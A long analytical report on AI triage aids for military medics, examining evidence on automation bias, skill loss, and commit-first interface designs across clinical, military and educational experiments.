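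Dstl's account doesn't give the number of participants or any results. Langford, writing in the UK Defence Journal, reported that the analysis was still under way. Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making* mentions early findings that a closer match in priorities could make medics more confident about delegating.

The company Kitware builds software for In the Moment. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that a phase of the programme beginning in April 2025 added cybersecurity and "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which AI acts without a person approving each decision. Medics who delegated triage this way would get even less practice than those who receive advice and then decide for themselves.

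In another study, planned for the summer of 2026 by the US Army Institute of Surgical Research, nine combat medics would treat simulated casualties in an evacuation vehicle. Each medic would work once with a remote adviser, once with a system that controls fluids automatically, and once with neither. Researchers planned to record workload, blood pressure and trust, but the plan did not include giving the medics wrong advice.

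### Trauma doctors against the clock

Some emergency staff already get triage advice from AI. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* surveyed nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai, where software recommends one of four urgency levels based on a patient's vital signs and complaint. The nurses had used it for at least three months. The survey measured their intention to use it but did not test how well they triaged with or without it.

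*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) comes closer to a medic's situation, because it tested trauma clinicians under time pressure. Thirty-five clinicians from six American hospital systems worked through 12 cases based on real emergencies at a children's hospital. In each, a voice described the patient for about a minute and a half while vital signs appeared on a monitor. The clinicians had to decide which life-saving treatments the child needed no later than 30 seconds after the voice stopped. In six cases, the screen then showed recommendations for or against a blood transfusion and brain surgery. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians knew the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

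Many clinicians decided too early for the advice to matter. In a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and gone on to the next case before it appeared. In another 31 decisions, the clinician had already answered correctly when a wrong recommendation appeared, and only two of those answers were changed. That rate, about 6 per cent, is similar to the rates in the radiotherapy and pathology experiments in which people also answered before seeing the advice. Clinicians who had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared were more vulnerable, and gave the wrong answer in six of 12 decisions.

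The clinicians resisted good advice almost as firmly as bad advice. On 66 occasions they saw a correct recommendation after choosing a wrong answer, and they changed only 15 of those answers.

Overall, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high in cases with recommendations and a summary of the patient's condition as in cases without AI. The recommendations probably don't explain all of that gain. When clinicians settled on an answer before any recommendation could appear, they were correct 64 per cent of the time in these cases, compared with 56 per cent in the cases without AI.

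The effect of AI advice on a medic would depend largely on whether it comes before or after the decision. On a first pass, a slow rating from APPRAISE-HRI would reach the medic too late to do much harm or good. A drone that ranks casualties before the medic reaches them would have more influence, for better or worse. This is an inference from findings on doctors who sat at a computer and had far more training than a medic.

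### Wrong advice with time to check

More time does not reliably protect doctors from flawed AI suggestions. The 44 physicians in the 2025 trial in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six written cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and got either ordinary or deliberately flawed suggestions from ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that their reasoning scored 84.9 per cent with the ordinary suggestions and 73.3 per cent with the flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

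Only three of the six cases had planted errors. If those three caused the whole difference, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. Consulting the model was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of them did so, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. However, no group worked without AI, so part of the difference came from losing the help of correct advice rather than from being misled.

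A trial published in September 2026 did have such a group. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI system listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one 74.6 per cent of the time with the AI and 62.3 per cent without it.

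When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8 per cent of consultations, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not see it. Most of the errors that looked like copying would therefore have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, and one researcher works for the company that makes the system. Consultations took about 11 per cent longer with the AI, a delay that would be harder to accept with casualties waiting.

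Doctors can reject most dangerous advice in the right conditions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a monitor and an actor playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluids and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system. When asked whether they would stop the AI's doses if they were about to be given automatically, the doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe ones, but also 29 per cent of the safe ones.

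Errors were easy to catch in the experiment because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had decided on their own doses first, and they had no time limit. They could also ask for a senior doctor's opinion, which junior doctors did 70 per cent of the time and senior doctors 28 per cent. The juniors stopped 79 per cent of the unsafe doses themselves, or 94 per cent counting the cases they referred to a senior. A medic with no radio link could not make those referrals. Umlauf and colleagues point out that remote mentoring can reduce an inexperienced provider's uncertainty, but it depends on communications that an enemy may disrupt.

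### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports what it calls the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In 2025, the researchers showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, usually from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

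In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong AI advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

The cadets had some training in AI, which may have helped them. They were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely above chance. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people who know a task well have good reason to keep their own answer. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the public gained experience with AI in that time.

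Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched. With the cadets' sensitivity, medics would benefit from an honest description of their software but be misled by a supplier's exaggeration.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates how often they turned down good advice. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the totals cover nearly every easy trial with AI advice. People who were already right, and got AI advice that agreed with them, therefore seem to be counted as rejecting it.

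The results are encouraging for medics, but the cadets only had to choose between two answers on a screen, which is much simpler than a medic's job. They also made a judgment before seeing any advice, and the experiment could not measure omission errors. But results from civilians may not carry over to soldiers either. *Leading the Convoy*, an older experiment, found that military and civilian participants saw the same situation differently and made different decisions.

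### How the settings differ

The table shows how each difference between hospital work and a medic's work would probably change the two effects. Hospital experiments support the wrong-advice entries on time and experience, and laboratory research on divided attention partly supports the entry on stress. The other entries are inferences.

| What is different for a medic | Following wrong advice | Doing worse without the software |
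|---|---|---|
| Less time per decision | Stronger if advice comes first, weaker if it comes late | No clear change |
| More stress and noise | Probably stronger | Probably stronger |
| Less experience | Stronger | Less skill to lose, but more risk of never acquiring it |
| Triage is rare | Could go either way | Stronger if exercises always use the software |
| The right answer often stays unknown | Stronger | Stronger |
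| Rank and orders | Stronger if orders favour the software | Weaker if orders require unaided practice |
| The software is missing more often | Weaker if medics see it fail in training | Weaker if they practise without it, but each loss of skill matters more |

Hospital triage nurses in China have three to five minutes to sort each patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. A medic making a first pass through a group of casualties has much less time. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists time limits and heavy workloads among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, but the trauma experiment suggests that this applies mainly when people see the advice before they decide. Time pressure doesn't erode skill, but it makes faded skill a bigger problem, because medics may still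 choose the right category but take too long, as the trainees who practised emergency airways did after a year.

Stress adds to mental load, which *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* names as a main cause of over-reliance, along with complex tasks and the work of checking. None of the experiments with wrong advice exposed people to gunfire or real blood, so they probably underestimate how often a medic would miss a casualty the software had not flagged. Stress can also make people reject good information. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, overrode correct information from the ship's combat system. The effect of stress on unaided skill is a guess, but a half-forgotten routine is more likely to break down under fire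 than in a quiet classroom test.

There is better evidence on how experience affects automation bias. In the mammography and radiography experiments, wrong advice misled beginners the most, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that juniors and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output. A new medic with sixteen weeks of medical training is probably closer to these groups than to a consultant, although the cadets' results suggest that thorough practice at one narrow task can make up for inexperience. A new medic is also probably more at risk of never acquiring triage skills than of losing them.

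A share of AI use that seems harmless in a hospital may not be harmless in a medical platoon, because medics practise triage much less often than specialists do their procedures. In a hypothetical example, an endoscopist who does 400 colonoscopies a year and uses AI for half of them still does 200 without it. A medic who sorts a group of casualties in four exercises a year, and uses an app in half of those, has only two chances to practise alone, and none if the app is on in all four. Most of the medic's decline would still come from ordinary forgetting, which is a minor concern in hospital studies of busy specialists. Rare use could reduce or increase automation bias, since the medic has less time to become complacent but also less time to learn where the app goes wrong.

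Medics also get less feedback than hospital staff. An endoscopist learns from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, and a radiologist can learn from later tests whether a suspicious mark was cancer. A medic hands the casualty to an evacuation crew and may never hear what the surgeons found. Even the outcome can be ambiguous, because a casualty who survives after urgent treatment may have needed it or may have been over-triaged. Without feedback, medics can't correct their own judgment or discover which of the app's ratings were wrong. Hospital staff have a milder form of this problem, since nobody tells endoscopists about the adenomas they miss.

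Orders could make a medic less free than a doctor to overrule the software. Some of the trauma clinicians worried that ignoring a recommendation would bring legal trouble, and one surgical resident expected that being junior would make them more afraid to contradict the AI. Kahn and colleagues warn that military procedures could instruct people to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, a medic who followed a wrong rating would be obeying an order, and training against automation bias would not help. In the intensive care experiment, doctors changed their doses only 5 per cent of the time when the actor playing the nurse urged them to accept the AI's advice. That result may not apply to a medic under pressure from a platoon sergeant, who, unlike the nurse, can give orders. Commanders could also use their authority to protect skill by making practice without the software compulsory.

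Software is also more likely to be unavailable in the field. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) notes that developers usually test medical AI in hospitals with stable connections and experienced teams, which disaster scenes and battlefields lack, and that vital signs there may be incomplete. Incomplete data could make the software wrong more often even when it is running. Regular failures in training might help by reminding medics not to depend on the app and forcing them to practise without it. The Japanese endoscopists, who regularly worked without AI, showed no decline. The worst case for a medic would be an app that worked in every exercise and failed in the first real attack, much as the accountants' software ran reliably for seven years before the firm removed it.

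## Is unaided triage skill worth keeping if software triages better?

Some unaided triage skills are worth keeping. Medics should still be able to spot a dying casualty, sort a group quickly and notice when the software gives absurd advice, because they may need these skills without warning. They could leave calculating scores and most record-keeping to software. The training time unaided triage deserves depends mainly on how many casualties medics will have to sort without the software.

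### The case for letting the skill go

Triage practice takes time from treatment practice, which many medics badly need. Of the nine National Guard medics whom Nichols and Noury tested, only four applied a tourniquet that stopped the blood flow, and a triage app can't do that for them. If software sorts casualties better than medics do, an army might save more lives by leaving the sorting to software and spending the training time on treatment.

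Confidence in their own skill can also lead people to overrule good advice. In the trauma experiment, clinicians who had a wrong answer usually kept it even after seeing a correct recommendation. Medics who trusted their own judgment less might follow more good advice.

Medicine has let skills go before. In the Newsweek article *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the American hospital group MetroHealth, says he once worried that young doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with calculators, which let mathematicians spend less time on arithmetic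 and more on hard problems.

Handing some decisions to software may also improve the ones medics still make. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) treats judgment as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload use up. On this view, a medic who lets software rank the first 20 casualties may think more clearly about the 21st. Triage is also emotionally hard. Carl Blaesing, who has worked in disaster response, told Defense and Munitions that making these decisions in real time is an "almost unbearable burden", especially when the responder knows the casualties. His employer, Battelle, develops triage software.

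Finally, an army might be able to rebuild the skill quickly. Park, Vassallo and colleagues (2026), in *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, gave British police, firefighters and ambulance staff 30 minutes' training in a new triage method. In a simulated incident with 37 casualties, they sorted 80.3 per cent correctly, compared with 79.3 per cent for ambulance staff using their usual, slower method. If half an hour is enough, units could drop triage from regular training and teach it just before deployment.

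That result is less impressive for a lone medic. The average of about ten seconds per casualty is the team's total time divided by the number of casualties, and at least ten people were working at once, so one person would need roughly 100 seconds per casualty, including urgent treatment. Experience also seems to have helped. When each service worked alone, ambulance teams sorted 88 per cent of casualties correctly with the new method, compared with 74 per cent for police and fire teams. Park and colleagues did not retest anyone later.

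### Does software triage better?

The case for dropping the skill depends on software being better at triage than medics, which nobody has yet shown for combat casualties. DARPA (2026) published results from its 2025 contest for algorithms that predict which trauma patients will need a life-saving intervention. DARPA scored the algorithms by balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of patients in need whom the algorithm identified and the percentage of other patients whom it correctly ruled out. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

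Using vital signs alone, algorithms from two of the nine competing teams scored above 80 per cent at predicting who would need treatment for a brain or nerve injury. No team's algorithm reached that level for the other five kinds of intervention, which included bleeding control and blood transfusion. When the algorithms also had injury details, laboratory results and treatment records, at least one team passed 80 per cent for each kind, but a medic at a roadside wouldn't have laboratory results. The algorithms have probably improved since 2025. DARPA's results don't include medics' scores on the same task, so they can't show that medics would have done better.

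Performance varies widely between products. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared two older chatbots with nurses in a children's emergency department. ChatGPT 4o chose the same urgency level as physicians for 76.1 per cent of patients, compared with 53.1 per cent for nurses and 47.0 per cent for Grok 3. Replacing the nurses' judgment with software could therefore have raised agreement with physicians by 23 percentage points or lowered it by six, depending on the chatbot.

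Some planned tests could not show that software is better than medics. *Integrating Wearable Sensor Data With an AI-Based, Protocol-Flexible Triage Platform* describes a combat system with a target of at least 85 per cent agreement with certified combat medics. This measure counts the software as wrong whenever it disagrees with the medics. A better test would compare both with what the casualties turned out to need.

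### Open surgery and navigation by the stars

Chehade's example is weaker for military medicine than for a city hospital. Trauma experts interviewed for *Decision-Making in Management of the Complex Trauma Patient* saw the decline of open surgical skills as a major challenge, especially in military and other poorly equipped settings. Hospitals also need these skills. *Assessment of Surgeon Performance of Advanced Open Surgical Skills* reports that open operations remain a substantial share of surgery and that surgeons must be able to switch to one in an emergency, yet new surgeons lack confidence in performing many open operations.

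*Status quo of operative training in emergency surgery in Germany* surveyed general and abdominal surgeons and found that most had little experience of emergency operations outside their specialty. Almost 90 per cent of them still thought every surgeon should master emergency surgery. None of these sources measured how many patients died because a surgeon lacked open-surgery skills, so they don't refute Chehade. But keyhole surgery could replace much open surgery because hospitals can count on having the equipment, whereas a medic may have to triage without an app.

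The US Navy resumed teaching navigation by the stars as a backup to GPS, even though the older method is far less accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015) explains that the academy dropped its celestial navigation course in 1998, and that the Navy ended all such training in 2006. The Navy resumed training for ship navigators in 2011, and the academy brought back brief lessons in 2015, mainly because of the threat of cyberattacks. A skilled navigator can use the stars to find a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, while GPS is accurate to within feet.

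The Navy also had years to rebuild the skill and could borrow materials from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. A medic whose app fails during an attack has no time to relearn triage.

### What unaided skill is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the skill matters. Suppose medics sort 85 per cent of casualties correctly with software. Without it, they sort 75 per cent correctly if they have kept their skill and 60 per cent if they have lost it. If s is the share of casualties they sort without software:

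overall accuracy = (1 − s) × aided accuracy + s × unaided accuracy

| Share of casualties sorted without software | Overall accuracy, skill kept | Overall accuracy, skill lost | Extra errors per 1,000 casualties if skill is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 82.5% | 15 |
| 40% | 81% | 75% | 60 |

If medics have to sort 40 per cent of casualties without the software, the loss of skill cancels its whole benefit. They sort 75 per cent of all casualties correctly, the same as medics who had never used it and had kept their skill. Above 40 per cent, medics would do better never to have had the software than to have it and lose their skill.

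The share must be of casualties, not hours, because medics make triage errors only when there is someone to triage. Suppose the software is down for 10 hours out of 100. If casualties arrive at a steady rate, medics will triage 10 per cent of them without it. But if casualties arrive six times as fast during those 10 hours, medics will triage 40 per cent of them without it, even though the army could report 90 per cent uptime.

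Outages could easily coincide with heavy fighting, since an enemy has most reason to jam signals during an attack. Even when the software is running, a medic with many casualties and one monitor will have to sort most of them before the app rates them. Errors may also do more harm when there are many casualties, because each helicopter place given to the wrong casualty keeps someone else waiting.

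The two unaided figures are within the range people score in exercises. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reports 75.4 per cent accuracy in a large hospital exercise, and 63.3 to 70.0 per cent in earlier work. In *Performance of Sieve versus SwissPre Prehospital Triage Algorithms*, 67 people sorted 30 simulated patients using one of two stepwise methods, and averaged 57 per cent with one and 52 per cent with the other. The 15-point fall and the 85 per cent are both assumptions. Ordinary forgetting could cause much of such a fall even without software.

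The calculation can also help in choosing between triage and treatment training. Suppose that one triage error in ten leads to a death. Keeping the skill would then save 1.5 lives per 1,000 casualties if medics sort 10 per cent of them without software, and six if they sort 40 per cent. If the same hours of tourniquet practice would save four, that practice would be the better use of time in the first case and triage practice in the second. These numbers are invented, and the choice is rarely so stark, since a triage refresher can be as short as a 10-minute talk.

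### Judging the software's advice

Skill also matters while the software is working, because someone has to catch its mistakes. The calculation above assumes that medics with software are right 85 per cent of the time whether or not they have kept their skill, which probably overstates the accuracy of those who have lost it. Suppose the software alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and skilled medics accept all its correct ratings and fix a quarter of its wrong ones. They would be right 85 per cent of the time, while medics who can't fix any would stay at 80 per cent.

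With that change, losing the skill lowers overall accuracy by six points instead of 1.5 when medics sort 10 per cent of casualties without software. When they sort 40 per cent without it, accuracy falls by nine points instead of six. So if outages are rare, unaided skill may be valuable mostly for checking the software.

This argument gets weaker as software improves. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, and medics fix a quarter of its errors but also reject one in 20 of its correct ratings, their final ratings will be right 91.5 per cent of the time, so they would do better to accept every rating. With software that good, medics should overrule it only when a rating is plainly absurd.

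An Australian experiment suggests that people can ignore bad advice when they can see the facts for themselves. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 military cadets and trainee officers (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian Army Journal). Each watched 12 short videos of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed how often participants chose correctly.

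The cadets knew that the labels could be wrong, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. They were also judging something visible, such as whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. A medic can likewise see a severed leg and reject a "low risk" rating, but can't see bleeding inside the abdomen and needs practice to recognise its outward signs.

### Moral deskilling

Triage also involves moral choices, such as when to stop treating someone who will probably die. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice. Vallor was writing about automated weapons and cyber defence, but the argument could extend to triage.

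Vallor argues that people acquire moral skill by repeatedly making moral decisions, much as they become honest by telling the truth. If machines take over those decisions, soldiers lose the practice. Giving a human the power to veto the machine doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor needs experience making such decisions to know when to overrule the machine. The supervisor may also have only a fraction of a second to decide, or have hundreds of machines to watch. Vallor thinks something would be lost even if the machines decided better than people.

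Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that soldiers don't learn right from wrong only in war. Vallor had illustrated military virtue with Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between US troops and fleeing villagers during the 1968 My Lai massacre, but Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a family that valued integrity and opposed racism. Most soldiers also see too little combat to form moral habits there. Similarly, few medics have sorted real casualties often enough for triage to have shaped their character. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause moral deskilling by changing how military institutions can act than by stopping individuals from developing good character.

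There is little evidence to settle this dispute. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual and narrative. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that the reasons an AI system gives can change people's moral judgments. That shows influence while the AI is present, but not a loss of moral skill afterwards. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), the philosopher Vallor accepts that technology could also strengthen moral skills.

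Vallor's 2013 remedy is to automate only decisions that people consistently get badly wrong, and otherwise use AI to give soldiers better information and feedback. In triage, software could report vital signs, remaining blood supplies and the next helicopter's arrival time, while the medic decides who waits. Medics would keep practising these decisions, but they would still carry the burden Blaesing describes. If software proved much better at predicting who will survive, refusing its advice to preserve the medic's moral skill would also lead to more deaths, which would be hard to justify to the casualties.

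### Which skills to keep

At the Newsweek event where Chehade spoke, Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked which skills clinicians need to retain. For triage, a medic should keep a skill if they would need it immediately in an outage, or if it helps them catch the software's mistakes. Software can take over a task if a medic who lost the software could manage with a card, a pencil or a short delay. The table applies these tests, which are based on reasoning rather than experiments.

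| Task | Needed at once in an outage? | Helps catch software errors? | Substitute | Keep or hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting who is dying | Yes | Yes | None | Keep |
| Sorting a group quickly | Yes | Yes | A card, but it is slower | Keep |
| Noticing absurd advice | No | Yes | None | Keep |
| Deciding who is expectant | Often | Yes | A senior clinician, if the radio works | Keep |
| Calculating scores | No | A little | A card or mental arithmetic | Hand over |
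| Keeping records | No | Rarely | Paper | Hand over |

Spotting the dying and sorting a group are most urgent on the first pass, when software is least likely to have produced a rating. Medics can probably keep these skills with little training, given how much a single short lesson taught the British police and the American soldiers. It makes more sense to preserve the ability to recognise a dying person than any particular set of categories. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) argues that doctors' skills can become inadequate when medicine redraws its disease categories. TCCC redrew its triage categories in 2025, but the signs of severe bleeding stayed the same.

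Noticing absurd advice takes less skill than repeating the whole assessment. The medic needs to know which signs are incompatible with a low rating and where the software tends to fail. Wood and Rebera compare this to how an animal handler learns to read subtle cues about what an animal is likely to do. Medics can learn where the software tends to fail only by using it, so some training should be done with it on.

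Calculating a score takes little judgment, and software is less likely than a tired medic to make an arithmetic mistake. The medic should still know roughly what the answer means. A pulse rate higher than the systolic blood pressure gives a shock index above 1, so a medic who sees a pulse of 130, a pressure of 80 and an index of 0.6 can tell there is an error without doing the division. Software can also keep the record of injuries and treatments, as long as medics carry paper cards and know how to fill them in.

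## Does committing to a judgment before seeing the advice help?

People who record their own judgment before they see a machine's advice are usually harder to mislead. They also tend to keep their wrong answers when the machine is right, so committing first helps most when the advice is often wrong. Almost no evidence shows whether committing first preserves skill, and none covers months of use.

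A commit-first interface hides the software's advice until the user has entered a judgment. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step at the moment of decision to interrupt a quick response and make the person think. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which doctors pause to reconsider, are older examples. Two similar designs show advice only when the user asks for it, or only after a delay.

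### Three kinds of forcing

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it misread a quarter of the meals. Some people immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Other groups had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

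| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Advice with forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly. Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong but barely changed the total, it must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72 to 67 per cent on these figures.

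People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though chance could explain those differences. The people who liked and trusted their version most did worst when the AI was wrong, so an army that chose an interface based on medics' preferences might choose the least safe one.

The evidence for showing advice only on request is weaker. Physicians in the Pakistan trial, who were trained in AI, could choose whether to consult the model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that they still ranked the right diagnosis first in only 76.1 per cent of cases with the flawed advice, compared with 90.5 per cent with the ordinary advice. Having to request advice makes little difference to someone who requests it straight away. This approach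 also relies on people knowing when they need help, which the doctors in the Czech ECG experiment judged poorly.

Asking people to reflect may not be enough either. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), asking users about their own confidence did not significantly change how well they used the AI's advice, and users still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

### Judging before or after the advice

The clearest result for committing first comes from teaching. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. All read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Half the recommendations were deliberately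 misleading.

When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it got both the plan and the reason right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the advice first. They copied the misleading recommendation completely in 25.8 per cent of cases, compared with 46.8 per cent for the advice-first group. They were about as accurate as the group without AI, so answering first seems to have removed most of the harm. When the advice was good, the two groups with AI scored almost the same, at 65.2 and 66.2 per cent.

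Doctors show a similar pattern. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion before judging for themselves. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the same research by the lead author's department, adds that physicians deferred to the AI most when a written explanation came first. So it may be safer for medics to see a fluent explanation after they have made their own judgment than before.

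The effect was much smaller among specialists. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years' experience. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag immediately reported that finding 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who gave their own answer before seeing it. The gap was only two points for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists checked those more carefully either way. Overall accuracy was 91 per cent when radiologists saw the AI's output immediately and 90 per cent when they answered first. The AI alone scored 94 per cent.

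Some experiments have found little or no benefit. Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which answering before seeing the advice made no difference, and one by Green and Chen in which it improved predictions only marginally.

In another trial with doctors, seeing the AI's opinion first may even have been better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent after revising. The true difference could be anywhere from about 8 points in favour of AI first to 2 points against. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient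 most.

This is consistent with the teaching experiment, because answering first protects people from bad advice and there was little of it in the trial. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI scored 87 per cent on its own, compared with 75 per cent for physicians using ordinary references.

### Keeping a wrong first answer

Answering first can backfire if people then refuse to change their minds. In Fogliato's study, the eight radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the AI's output. They kept their own answer in about 95 per cent of the cases where they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Compared with the radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

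Other doctors have changed their minds more readily. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it 35 to 47 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's output. However, three specialists who used the AI from the start did as well as or better than those who answered first. The trauma clinicians in the earlier timed experiment fell in between, correcting 23 per cent of their wrong answers.

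People may keep a wrong answer because reconsidering it takes effort or because they feel committed to it. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which people regretted a decision more if they had changed their minds, even when the change improved the result. A medic who has told a stretcher team that a casualty can wait has another reason not to reverse the decision.

### When the step pays off

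Whether answering first improves accuracy overall depends on aid reliability, r. It helps when the errors it prevents outnumber the good advice it makes people reject:

(1 − r) × (accuracy gained when advice is wrong) > r × (accuracy lost when advice is right)

The break-even point is where the two sides are equal:

break-even r = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

| Experiment | Gain when advice is wrong | Loss when advice is right | Break-even reliability |
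|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (three kinds of forcing) | 19 points | about 5 points | 79% |
| Fogliato and colleagues (clearest findings only) | 4 points | 2 points | 67% |
| Yan | 16 points | 1 point | 94% |

If an aid's reliability is above the figure in the last column, people would do better to see the advice first. These estimates are rough because the losses are small and hard to measure. Yan's results are compatible with a loss of up to about 12 points, which would lower the break-even point from 94 to 57 per cent.

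An app may also be less reliable in war than it was in hospitals, and the medic might not find out for weeks. Committing first slightly reduces accuracy while the app works well, but limits the damage when it doesn't. This makes it worthwhile when nobody has tested the app on similar casualties, and less so when the app has a long record of accuracy in the same conditions.

### Does it preserve skill?

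Committing first could preserve skill because the medic keeps practising. Suppose a medic sorts 15 casualties in each of four exercises a year, always with the app on. If the app shows its rating first, the medic may make no independent judgments. If the medic has to answer first, the medic makes 60 in the same exercises. Wu and colleagues, who studied people learning logic puzzles, argue that the effect of AI on learning depends on whether using it preserves or displaces the mental work that people learn from.

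Yan's experiment has the longest follow-up, at about two weeks. The trainee teachers who returned worked through six new scenarios without AI. Those who had answered first got 47.2 per cent right, those who had seen the advice first got 40.8 per cent, and those who had never had AI got 45.2 per cent. These differences could be due to chance, though their order is what one would expect if answering first preserved skill. Twelve scenarios without feedback are also very little practice, so even a real effect would be hard to detect. The experiment does not show how months of use would affect skill.

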